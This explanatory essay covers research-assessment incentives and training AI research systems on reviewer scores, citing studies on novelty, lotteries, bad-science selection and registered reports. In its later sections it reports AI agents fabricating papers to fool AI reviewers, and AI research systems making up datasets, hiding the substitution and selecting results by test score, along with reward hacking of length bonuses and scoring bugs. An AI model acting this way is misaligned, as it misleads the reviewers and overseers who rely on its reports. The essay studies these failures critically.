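Ulf Sandström and Peter van den Besselaar, two of Butler's critics, measured how many additional highly cited papers (those in the top 10%) each of 17 countries gained as its research spending rose. In their own summary for ScienceNordic, *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science*, they explain that they chose this measure over simply dividing papers by money because countries count research spending differently.

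Differences in funding explained nearly 70% of the variation between countries. For each increase in spending, countries that gave out more money through competitive project grants gained fewer highly cited papers, while countries in which experts regularly evaluated past research gained considerably more. More power for university managers was associated with lower efficiency.

This gives some support to the panels, but not much to the British system as a whole. The UK evaluates past research but also relies heavily on project grants, and it gained less from its spending than the Netherlands or Spain did. The analysis covers only 17 countries, and several features tend to occur together, so it cannot show which feature made the difference. The researchers call their conclusions provisional. They also measure success by citations, so an evaluation that taught scientists to collect citations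 would appear to have improved research.

### The retreat from metrics

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers drew up in 2012, asks institutions not to use a journal's impact factor to judge an individual paper or scientist. A few highly cited papers can supply most of a journal's citations, so its average is a poor guide to any particular article. British panels may not use impact factors at all. The Leiden Manifesto is less restrictive, allowing metrics to support expert judgement but asking evaluators to account for differences between fields and to let researchers check the data about themselves.

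The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) turned similar principles into commitments in 2022. Its members, mainly European universities, funders and academies, agree to base assessment primarily on qualitative judgement, centred on peer review and supported by metrics. They also agree to publish action plans and report progress. These documents have changed what institutions say they value, but there is little evidence yet that they have changed which researchers get jobs or improved the research.

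Some of the evidence against metrics came from the tools that expert panels used. The national assessment Excellence in Research for Australia began in 2010 with a list that sorted journals into four ranks. A year later the responsible minister dropped the ranks, partly because research managers were setting targets for publication in the top two. The list was meant to help panels judge whole disciplines, but universities had made it a rule for individual researchers. Norway's journal levels created a similar temptation.

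Australia later gave up the assessment too, after a last round in 2018. The government cancelled the next round and accepted a review's advice not to continue. Unlike Britain, New Zealand graded each academic individually, through its Performance-Based Research Fund. Its government cancelled the round planned for 2026 while it reviewed university funding.

Britain's science minister paused REF 2029 in September 2025. It has since resumed, with weights of 55% for outputs, 25% for impact and 20% for a new element called "strategy, people and research environment". The new element relies mainly on written statements, because a pilot found few measures of research environment that were fair and not too burdensome. Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* reports that panellists have debated what evidence universities should give for their claims and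 how to audit them. In it, a senior professor warns that universities may be tempted to embellish the statements and that language models could make them all sound alike. One member of the pilot panel expected misrepresentation to be hard to prove unless it involved a technical breach of the rules.

Innovate UK's *Research England confirms university funding changes from 2027-28* describes a commitment to maintain core funding of at least £2.2 billion a year, but the formula for distributing it may change. In Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*, the government's choice to lead Research England says he expects a simpler formula to be ready when the 2029 REF results come out.

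### AI reviewers as a source of reward

A REF panel takes about a year, whereas a language model can review a paper in minutes. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build such a reviewer. Developers can train one model on tens of thousands of human reviews, have several models check different aspects of a paper, or use reinforcement learning to reward reviews that resemble good human ones.

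Some developers then use automated reviews as a reward for writing papers. In CycleResearcher, one model learns to imitate human referees' scores, and another learns to write manuscripts that the first scores highly. Weng and colleagues reported in 2025 that these manuscripts averaged 5.36 in simulated review, compared with 5.24 for preprints by human researchers and 5.69 for accepted papers. The system's own reviewer gave those scores, so the result mainly shows that training raised the reward it was meant to raise.

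By the usual test, AI reviewers agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, about 31% of the points that GPT-4 raised on papers from *Nature* journals overlapped with those of a human referee, compared with about 29% between two human referees. Also in 2024, the developers of The AI Scientist, an early automated research system, had a model predict acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing and, by the developers' estimate, 66% for human referees. Newer models may do better, but matching human referees is a modest achievement because they agree only weakly with each other.

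An average also doesn't show which kinds of paper the judges disagree about. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which language models paid more attention to technical validity than human experts did and less to novelty. It also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human evaluators were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o, an older model, was not. An AI researcher trained on scores from such a judge would learn to write careful papers about familiar questions.

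An AI researcher rewarded for reviewers' scores might also learn to write papers about experiments that never happened. In one adversarial test that Liu and colleagues describe, AI agents trying to deceive AI reviewers fabricated papers without running any experiments. The highest acceptance rate in the test was 82%. Some reviewers noticed possible misconduct and still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance. Developers could partly fix this by letting a serious integrity concern overrule the score, but that would only help when a reviewer notices a problem.

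In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, an auditor detected hidden methodological problems in AI research with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% when it also had records of the work, such as code and logs. The researchers constructed the test set, so the rates may differ in practice. Still, the gap suggests that much of the reviewers' weakness comes from seeing only the manuscript.

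UKRI plans to test AI assessment of grant applications. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, UKRI will begin by comparing an AI system's assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. This is a sensible first step, but it cannot show how the system would handle applications that other models have revised to score well.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

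Liu and colleagues use a game to study what happens when authors and reviewers both adapt. Authors either write whatever reviewers are most likely to accept or explore uncertain questions. Reviewers either rely on superficial signs of quality or check the work carefully. People and AI systems can use any of these strategies, and the strategies that bring higher rewards become more common.

In their main example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author. An acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory one costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of the first kind and 65% of the second, while superficial reviewers do the reverse. If y is the share of superficial reviews, the payoffs are:

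acceptance-oriented: 0.45 + 0.2y − 0.1

exploratory: 0.65 − 0.2y − 0.2

The first exceeds the second when y is above 0.25. Authors therefore start to abandon exploration while three-quarters of reviews are still careful, because the other kind of paper takes less effort to write.

Reviewers save time by reading superficially, and they save more when authors submit many low-effort papers. In the example, superficial review becomes the better choice for reviewers once more than half of the authors write for acceptance. This produces two stable states. Either all authors explore and all reviewers check carefully, or all authors write for acceptance and all reviewers read superficially. In the second state, a single author who starts exploring loses acceptances, and a single reviewer who starts checking carefully only gains work.

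Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts look the same. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an acceptance-oriented one has a value of 0.6, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. All these numbers are illustrative, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, and the conclusion depends on them. If acceptance-oriented papers had a value of 1.2, the same shift in behaviour would raise the value per submission to 0.78.

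In the game, an institution could end the bad state by paying for careful audits of randomly chosen submissions. Even if all ordinary reviews are superficial, authors prefer to explore when audits cover more than 75% of papers, since fewer than a quarter then receive a superficial review. An extra reward of more than 0.2 for careful reviewing also works. Support can be temporary if it lasts until enough people have changed for the good state to sustain itself. When 80% of authors and reviewers start with the bad strategies, a reward of 0.3 has to last about 43 units of the model's time, though nobody knows how many years that would be.

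The good state can disappear altogether when papers take little time to produce. Suppose acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers in the time an explorer needs for one. Even if every reviewer is careful, these authors earn 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70, while explorers earn 0.45. AI systems make this difference in speed more realistic. A limit on submissions per author might restore the good state, but it would also restrict productive researchers who do good work.

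The model ignores the fact that researchers can mix the two strategies, and its payoffs leave out the reputation an author may lose if results fail later. The cycle forms only if extra submissions make reviewers read more superficially and this changes what authors write. Nobody has measured how strong either effect is among real reviewers and authors.

AI training is a simpler case, but worse in one respect. When developers reward a model with scores from a fixed AI reviewer, they choose the share of superficial reviews, and the model adapts to that reviewer thousands of times without competition from careful reviewers. Developers could also use random audits, but each audit would need a judge who can tell whether the research is sound.

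Kirgis and colleagues used such judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), the study in which experts rejected both papers by a Claude Opus 4.8 agent. The experts had written unpublished conference papers, and the agent worked on the same questions without access to their answers. The agent completed all of the engineering, so a reviewer who checked only whether the code ran would have found little to object to. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, gave similar results when it was run on one of the questions.

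These judges had already worked on the question and knew which approaches had failed, so they were much harder to impress with a well-organised manuscript. They may also have been too strict, since researchers can prefer their own way of answering a question. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. A training process could not use this method at scale, because every question needs a researcher with an unpublished answer, and once that answer is published, later models may have had access to it.

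## How rewards narrow the choice of research questions

The agent whose two papers the experts rejected worked on questions other people had chosen. Most researchers choose their own questions, and they consider the rewards each is likely to bring. If funders and employers reward steady success, researchers do better to choose a question with a fairly predictable answer, even when a riskier one could teach the field much more. Economists have looked for this effect in citation records and grant programmes. Si and colleagues saw something close to it in a model they trained on the results of its own ideas.

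### Average results and best results

Suppose a safe project always produces a result worth 1, while a risky project has a 1% chance of a breakthrough worth 50 and otherwise produces nothing. A researcher with one project to show at the next review should choose the safe one. So should a funder who cares about the total, because 100 safe projects are worth 100 and 100 risky ones are worth only 50 on average.

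The ranking reverses if only the best result matters. The best of 100 safe projects is still worth 1. The probability that at least one of 100 risky projects succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the best of them is worth about 32 on average. Even with only three attempts, the best risky project is worth about 1.5 on average, more than the best safe one.

Whether to add up the value of all the projects or count only the best one depends on the research. Treatments for different diseases add up because each is useful without the others, but engineers looking for the fastest program for a single task use the best one and discard the rest. A funder with hundreds of projects can also absorb many failures, whereas one failure may end the career of a researcher on a three-year contract. Rewarding each researcher for reliable output gives the funder a safer set of projects than it would have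 chosen.

*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward of a model's answers. After training, developers often have the model write many answers and use only the highest-scoring one, so the result depends on how good its rare best answers are. Training directly for the best of N answers would take roughly N answers per question at each step, which is often impractical.

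### Novel papers and early citations

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested whether unusual research has this risky profile. They tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles from 2001, in all disciplines, over many years. They counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it as more novel when those journals came from distant fields.

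In the long run, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% of cited papers in their field and year than comparable papers without new combinations. In absolute terms, this raises a 1% chance to about 1.4%. Citations to novel papers also varied more. Among papers with equal numbers of citations, the novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by a top paper.

Wang and colleagues found that this advantage took time to appear. Novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their early years, and they typically appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected. A committee that counts recent citations would therefore mark down some papers that it would have rewarded had it waited longer, and a model trained on recent papers to predict citations could learn the same preference.

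The measure of novelty is crude, because an author can cite two distant journals for a trivial reason, and an original proof may cite only familiar ones. The data also leave out projects that never led to a paper, so they probably understate the risk of novel work.

Journal rankings can discourage researchers from unusual topics more directly. Rafols and colleagues (2012), in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, compared three British centres for innovation studies with three leading British business schools. The innovation centres drew on more disciplines, but the ranking that business schools commonly used made the business schools look better, because its top journals covered a narrower range of disciplines than its lower-ranked ones. Citation data did not support that assessment. The comparison shows that an academic in one of the innovation centres would have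 had a reason to give up an interdisciplinary project, but it doesn't show that anyone did, and it covers only six units and one ranking.

### Funding that tolerates failure

Giving researchers more time is one possible safeguard. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, supports selected biomedical scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder, have shorter review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance, and a failed project makes renewal unlikely. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this difference to study how incentives affect scientists.

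Azoulay and colleagues tracked 73 scientists from their HHMI appointments, made between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. Because HHMI picks people who are already successful, the researchers compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers, rather than with ordinary NIH grantees. They estimated each control scientist's chance of receiving an HHMI appointment, given their record, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed. If HHMI scientists went from two top papers to four while similar scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be one paper.

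The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than this comparison predicted, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new topics more often and had more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than any they had written before. We would expect more hits and more flops from people who had started to take bigger risks.

The matching can use only what appears in a scientist's record, while HHMI's reviewers could also judge the candidates' plans and may have recognised promise that the citations did not yet reflect. HHMI also provides more money and a famous name, which may attract more citations to work of the same quality. The design can't separate the effects of these advantages from that of the longer horizon. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and points out that HHMI funds a narrow elite. Azoulay has said that it isn't clear how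 well the model would scale.

### Drawing lots for grants

Another safeguard is a partial lottery, in which referees remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. Panels often average their referees' scores, which hurts proposals that divide opinion. A proposal with scores of 10, 10 and 4 averages 8 and loses to one that three referees each give 8.5. A lottery does not favour unusual research, but it stops a panel from filtering out such research at the last stage. If 10 of 100 sound proposals are unusual and the funder can support 20, the draw will fund two of the unusual ones on average.

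The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have since tried versions of this. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in New Zealand. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants but only 40% for other kinds of grant, and support was higher among those who had won. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, although supporters of lotteries often hope to save that time. The British Academy reported that its lottery attracted more applications, from a wider range of researchers.

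These trials show that lotteries are workable, but not whether they lead to more breakthroughs. A lottery is in principle an ideal experiment, because only chance separates the winners from the losers, but breakthroughs are rare. To reliably detect a rise in breakthroughs from 1% to 1.4% of grants, a study would need roughly 12,000 grants in each group, far more than these schemes have awarded.

### A model trained on its own experiments

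AI developers can run thousands of projects and see directly how a reward affects the choice of questions. The second task in the experiments by Si and colleagues was to improve a program that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems. With the original program, the small model reached 48.0% accuracy on a set of test problems. In each round, an open model called Qwen3-30B proposed 256 changes to the program. The reward for each change was the accuracy the small model reached within a fixed training time, or 0 if the code failed.

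Over 40 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best result in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. The final average was still well below the 0.480 the model would have earned by leaving the program unchanged, because failed experiments counted as zero and many of the others made the program worse.

On the other task, training a small language model faster, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. Much of this gain may have come from fewer crashes. The unaltered code scored about 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched that score, a rise in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would have produced the same improvement.

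The proposals also became much less varied. In the first round, 51 of 128 used one of two simple ideas. By the last round, 119 of 128 did. One idea replaces the method for rescaling the numbers inside the network with another standard method. The other averages the network's weights over several recent points in its training. Both require only a small change to the code and reliably earned a positive reward.

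More complicated ideas were more likely to fail to run, and the scoring penalised failure heavily. Even an idea as good as the best one in the study would have had to run without error more than 96% of the time to match the average reward for changing nothing. The model's reasoning before each proposal also became shorter. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which crashed more often, so training favoured shorter reasoning. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the two ideas that came to dominate.

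A score of zero also doesn't distinguish a bad idea from a good idea with a bug. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84% of them ran, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 implemented them. Better coding models should therefore weaken this pressure, but they would not remove it, because the reward would still depend on the average.

### What search found, and three failed remedies

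Score-guided search, which shows a model its earlier ideas without changing its weights, did much better with far fewer experiments. On the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% within 500 ideas, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the language-model task, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

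This comparison is biased towards search because the search used stronger models than the reinforcement learning. Only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on. Sonnet had its best result in the second round, and it spent the later rounds exploiting its early discovery that a simpler training algorithm worked better than the original. GPT-5 also stopped improving early. The narrow win over the student is weak evidence too, because both results are the highest of many attempts on the same test problems.

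Si and colleagues tried three changes to the reinforcement learning, all on the mathematics task. First, they added ideas from the previous round to the prompt, which brought no clear improvement. Next, they gave the model a bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output. Its reasoning stopped getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise. The bonus was larger than the average accuracy at the start, so a model could gain more by writing at length than by having useful ideas.

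The third change penalized repetition. A program counted the words and word fragments that a new idea shared with ideas from the previous round, and reduced the reward if the overlap was large. The ideas stayed varied by this measure, but the results were not markedly better than without the penalty. Si and colleagues stopped these attempts early, so longer runs or different settings might have worked. A more basic weakness of counting shared words is that a model can describe the same method in new words.

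### Different words for the same method

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found this pattern in models they trained to suggest improvements to software, using the history of changes. They then applied reinforcement learning, with scores from a verifier model that predicts whether a change will help. A separate language model sorted the suggestions into families of methods. During training, measures of variety in method fell by 18–29%, while measures of variety in wording changed by only 2–8%. Scores rose on the training tasks, but the average score on other tasks fell slightly.

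A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. As its accuracy at ranking pairs of changes rose from 55% to 83%, the share of suggestions from the most common family grew from 49.1% to 62.5%. This is probably because the verifier was predicting immediate gains. In a product recommendation system, a new formula for the training loss may help at once, while a better model of customers' various interests may help only after several rounds of work. A better verifier identifies the quick gains more reliably, so training concentrates on them faster.

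Zou and colleagues' remedy lowers the rewards for suggestions from families that usually score well, but exempts the best suggestion in each family. Suppose three suggestions for a new loss formula score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and one about customers' interests scores 0.65. If the correction for loss formulas is 0.1, the first keeps its 0.8 and the other two drop to 0.6. The suggestion about customers' interests now ranks second instead of last.

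On a benchmark built from the same public contest that Si and colleagues used, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the largest family's share of suggestions from 42% to 62%, and the remedy brought it down to 34%. A standard bonus for randomness in the model's output left it at 64%. This agrees with earlier research, discussed in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which found such bonuses insufficient once a model is confident in an inferior solution. But the remedy's practical gain was modest. In real tests on a commercial recommendation system, the chance that at least one of the top three suggestions helped rose from 79% to 83%, and the chance that the top suggestion helped rose from 68% to 69%.

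Rewards can narrow a model's choices without changing its weights. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models edit a program repeatedly, without training them, and kept each edit that improved a score. Over 500 steps, the text of the edits stayed as varied, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50–70%. Making the model's output more random hardly helped. After 300 steps, the number of kinds had fallen by 61%, compared with 68% at the normal setting.

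Their own remedy favours neglected kinds of edit, rejects edits that resemble recent ones, and occasionally undoes changes that don't help on a separate test. This limited the fall in variety to 21%, with almost no loss in the score. Without the remedy, only 41% of the improvement carried over to tests that no part of the system had used, compared with 74% with it. This suggests that the models without the remedy had not simply settled on what works. Variety alone is not enough, because edits drawn at random from a fixed collection carried over about as well but produced only about half the improvement.

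AI researchers may start out with some of this narrowness. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), Trehan and Chopra asked eight models to choose between the next step that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. For 24 of 80 pairs, at least four models consistently chose the alternative, often one that extended a method to larger or more general cases. The recommended steps weren't necessarily better. If models from different companies share such preferences, a laboratory that uses several of them will get less variety than it expects.

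### Rewarding the best attempt

The remedies so far keep the average as the goal and add variety to it. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the goal. They train a model on a single problem and keep only the best solution, so the model's average performance doesn't matter to them. Instead of the average reward, their method maximises:

log of the average of e^(βR)

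R is the reward, and β determines how strongly the highest rewards dominate. When β is close to zero, the method ranks options by their average reward. With β at 0.1, the average of e^(βR) in the earlier example is 1.11 for the safe project and 0.99 + 0.01 × e⁵, or 2.47, for the risky one, so training would now favour the risky project. The method adjusts β during training because too large a value early on makes training unstable, and too small a value later gives small improvements almost no effect.

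The researchers tested the parts of their method on the task of writing a program for graphics processors that runs as fast as possible. Each version of the method had 25,600 attempts. The best human-written program took 1,371 microseconds.

| What training rewarded | Best time when building on earlier solutions (microseconds) | Best time when starting afresh (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the best attempts | 1,203 | 5,274 |
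| The average attempt | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Training for the average was barely better than no training. Training for the best attempts cut the time by a further 39%, but only when the model could build on earlier solutions. Without those solutions, the choice of reward made almost no difference. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. The table also covers only one problem, which has a precise score.

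In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage in a different design. They train one model to write the instructions and tools that a second, unchanged model uses to search for solutions. Their reward, which combines a comparison with the group average and extra weight for the best in the group, outperformed standard GRPO. They also guard against narrowing by developing a second set of instructions alongside the current best, preferably one that adds something new.

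Rewarding the best attempt gives errors in the score far more influence than rewarding the average does. A bug that gives one proposal in 1,000 a score of 20 adds only 0.02 to the average, but training for the best attempts would teach the model to trigger the bug again. Ma and colleagues therefore added a separate check for solutions that exploit the evaluation, since a high score can come from either a discovery or an error.

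## How rewards for positive results select unreliable methods

A positive result in science, meaning one that supports the hypothesis, is as ambiguous as a high score because it can come from a real effect or from a chance pattern in the data. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers need publications to get jobs. If careless methods produce more positive results than careful ones, careless researchers will tend to have longer publication lists.

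### How many positive results are false

The share of false findings among positive results depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Power, W, is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. The significance level, α, is the probability that it reports an effect that does not exist, and many fields set it at 5%. The share of positive results that are false, called the false discovery rate, is:

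false discovery rate = (1 − b) × α / (b × W + (1 − b) × α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the true ones. They also obtain positive results for 5% of the 900 false ones, which is 45. So 45 of their 125 positive results, or 36%, are false, even though every study kept to the 5% limit on false positives. If half of the hypotheses had been true, only about 6% of the positive results would have been false.

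Low power makes the problem worse. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not rise over that period, even though a well-known 1962 article had urged psychologists to raise it. With 24% power, the researchers in the example would detect only 24 true effects, and 65% of their positive results would be false.

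### How careless laboratories take over

Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to test whether competition for publications could explain why poor methods last. It contains 100 laboratories, each with an effort level, e, from 1 to 100, representing how rigorously it works. In the main version, all laboratories have 80% statistical power.

In each round, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e, so more careful laboratories run fewer studies. It tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. If the hypothesis is false, the laboratory still gets a positive result with probability:

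α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

The program publishes every positive result and no negative ones. At the end of each round, it draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest of them. It then draws another ten at random and copies the one that has earned the most credit from publications. The copy has the same level of effort as the original, occasionally with a small random change.

These formulas give the following results for three levels of effort:

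| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | False positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | True findings among them | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

All laboratories start with an effort of 75. Those that happen to work a little less carefully publish more and are copied more often, so average effort falls and false discoveries increase. As with the quick and careful laboratories in the earlier example, nobody has to cheat or respond to the reward. The careless laboratories even make slightly more true discoveries, because they test more hypotheses, but readers cannot tell these from the false ones.

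In another version of the model, effort stays fixed and power can change. Power and the false positive rate both rise to 100%, so every study supports its hypothesis. Smaldino and McElreath consider this unrealistic because institutions can check at least some aspects of power. Referees find it much harder to assess a laboratory's false positive rate.

### Why replication only slows the decline

Repeating published studies did not stop the decline in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, even under very favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had earned from that finding. Replications rose from 1% of studies, roughly the rate in psychology, to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When the researchers fixed the rate at 25% or even 50%, effort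 fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

The program copies the most successful of ten laboratories, so the average matters little. Suppose five of the ten are careful and have 8 papers each. The other five are careless and have 20 papers each, but each careless laboratory has a 70% chance of having been ruined by a failed replication. On average, the careless laboratories do far worse. But there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of them has escaped, and the program then copies a careless laboratory. Academic careers can work like this when hundreds of people compete for one post.

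Replication looks more promising in a different model. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) assumes that a journal or conference properly checks a share q of the claims it receives and judges the rest by appearances. Researchers divide their effort between being right and looking right. Looking right is rewarded only when a claim goes unchecked, so the reward shrinks as q rises and disappears when the venue checks everything. The two models give different results because these researchers respond to their expected reward, whereas the simulation copies whoever was luckiest. Replication should therefore work better where careers depend less on being at the very top.

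It also has to keep pace with the number of claims. In the model by You and colleagues, the correlation between a paper's score and its true value is:

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

Here r is the variance of the errors in judging by appearances, divided by the variance of true value. Let r be 1, and suppose a field can check 100 claims a year. The correlation is 0.89 if the field receives 200 claims, and falls to 0.74 if AI systems raise that number to 1,000. The formula assumes these errors are unrelated to true value, so it would understate the damage if researchers with weak papers worked hardest to make them look good.

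### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation shows that selection can make methods unreliable without anyone being dishonest, but it doesn't show how fast this would happen in practice. Each run lasted a million rounds, and a laboratory survived for about 100, so a run covered about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. Smaldino and McElreath point out that real researchers also copy successful colleagues, which would speed up the process.

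The simulated laboratories earn credit only for the number of results they produce, and no one judges the quality of their work. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees do judge quality, and that in some fields this may be enough to keep standards high. The base rate of true hypotheses is also fixed at 10%, so a laboratory cannot do better by developing a good theory and testing more plausible hypotheses, even though, according to the false-discovery formula, this would probably help a great deal.

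The assumption that effort leaves power unchanged is also questionable. A laboratory that demands stronger evidence before it reports an effect will usually miss some real effects too. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) changes the model so that effort can reduce true positives as well as false ones. In the changed model, more rigour is not always better for science, because it can lead a field to miss discoveries.

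The survey of statistical power fits the simulation, but it doesn't show that selection caused the low power. Large samples are expensive, and many researchers misunderstand power, so power might have stayed low even if universities had ignored publication counts.

### Publishing a study before anyone knows the result

The careless laboratories gain most of their advantage from the simulated journals' refusal to publish negative results. A laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes two and a half times as many papers as one with an effort of 75, but it would publish only 22% more if the journals published every study.

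Registered reports apply this remedy in real journals. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the two stages. Before collecting data, the authors submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If the referees and editor approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. They can make only minor changes, with the editor's permission, but can add exploratory analyses at the end. Because referees see the design first, they can also reject careless studies. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

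A parapsychology journal had already introduced a similar system in the mid-1970s, as Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) report in *Registered reports*. They compared the journal's registered and ordinary papers over seventeen years and found circumstantial evidence that registration reduced questionable practices. Parapsychology is an unusually revealing field for this comparison because every positive result is false if the effects it studies don't exist.

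The clearest measurement comes from psychology, where 44% of registered reports supported their hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers (Scheel and colleagues, 2021, summarised in *Preregistration in practice*). Two other comparisons found smaller gaps, 48% against 66% and 64% against 79%. Both also included studies that were preregistered without any promise of publication, which may partly explain why the gaps were smaller.

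Authors choose whether to use the format, and they may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt, such as published findings that they suspect will not replicate. That would lower the share of positive results even if the format did not change how people work. But this cannot easily explain a gap as large as the one Scheel and colleagues found. If 80% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers were true and every study had 80% power, full and honest reporting would produce about 65% positive results. Even if every hypothesis were true, the figure would be only 80%. A literature with ordinary power can reach 96% only if researchers leave out negative results or turn some of them into positive ones.

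A badly designed study can miss a real effect, so fewer positive results are not in themselves an improvement. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared the quality of 29 registered reports with that of 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and found no difference in novelty or creativity. However, readers can often recognise a registered report, and those who approve of the format may have rated it generously.

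Registered reports suit research that starts with a clear hypothesis. A chemist screening thousands of compounds for anything interesting cannot write the analysis plan in advance, and a plan that allows only minor changes gets in the way when early results suggest a better experiment. Researchers can still explore first and then submit a registered report to confirm what they found, if they have the resources for a second study. Reliable findings may also remain disconnected, and *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that a field could fail to build cumulative knowledge even if every finding replicated.

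### How AI research systems choose what to report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for similar problems in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper. They invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it before. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

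In the first test, each system chose four of 20 datasets to evaluate its method on. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored the datasets' difficulty, and in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly without information about earlier results. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

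The researchers then checked for data leakage, which occurs when a method learns from the data later used to test it. They gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and in three of these it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs. The finished papers often did not mention the substitution.

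Luo and colleagues found that the systems chose between measures of accuracy arbitrarily, with no sign that they picked the one that made their results look better. When the prompt listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs.

The strongest evidence of selective reporting came from the step in which each system chooses which of its experiments to pursue or report. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to make this choice using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores within sets of five experiments, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score.

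| System | Chose the experiment with the best training and validation results: original / reversed test scores | Chose the experiment with the worst: original / reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% / 43.5% | 1% / 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% / 31.5% | 0% / 49% |

Both systems therefore chose partly by test score, which inflates the reported result. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test has 500 examples, the highest score will average about 72.4%. This particular fault comes from the systems' design. The developers let the selecting model see the test scores, and removing those scores from its input would fix it.

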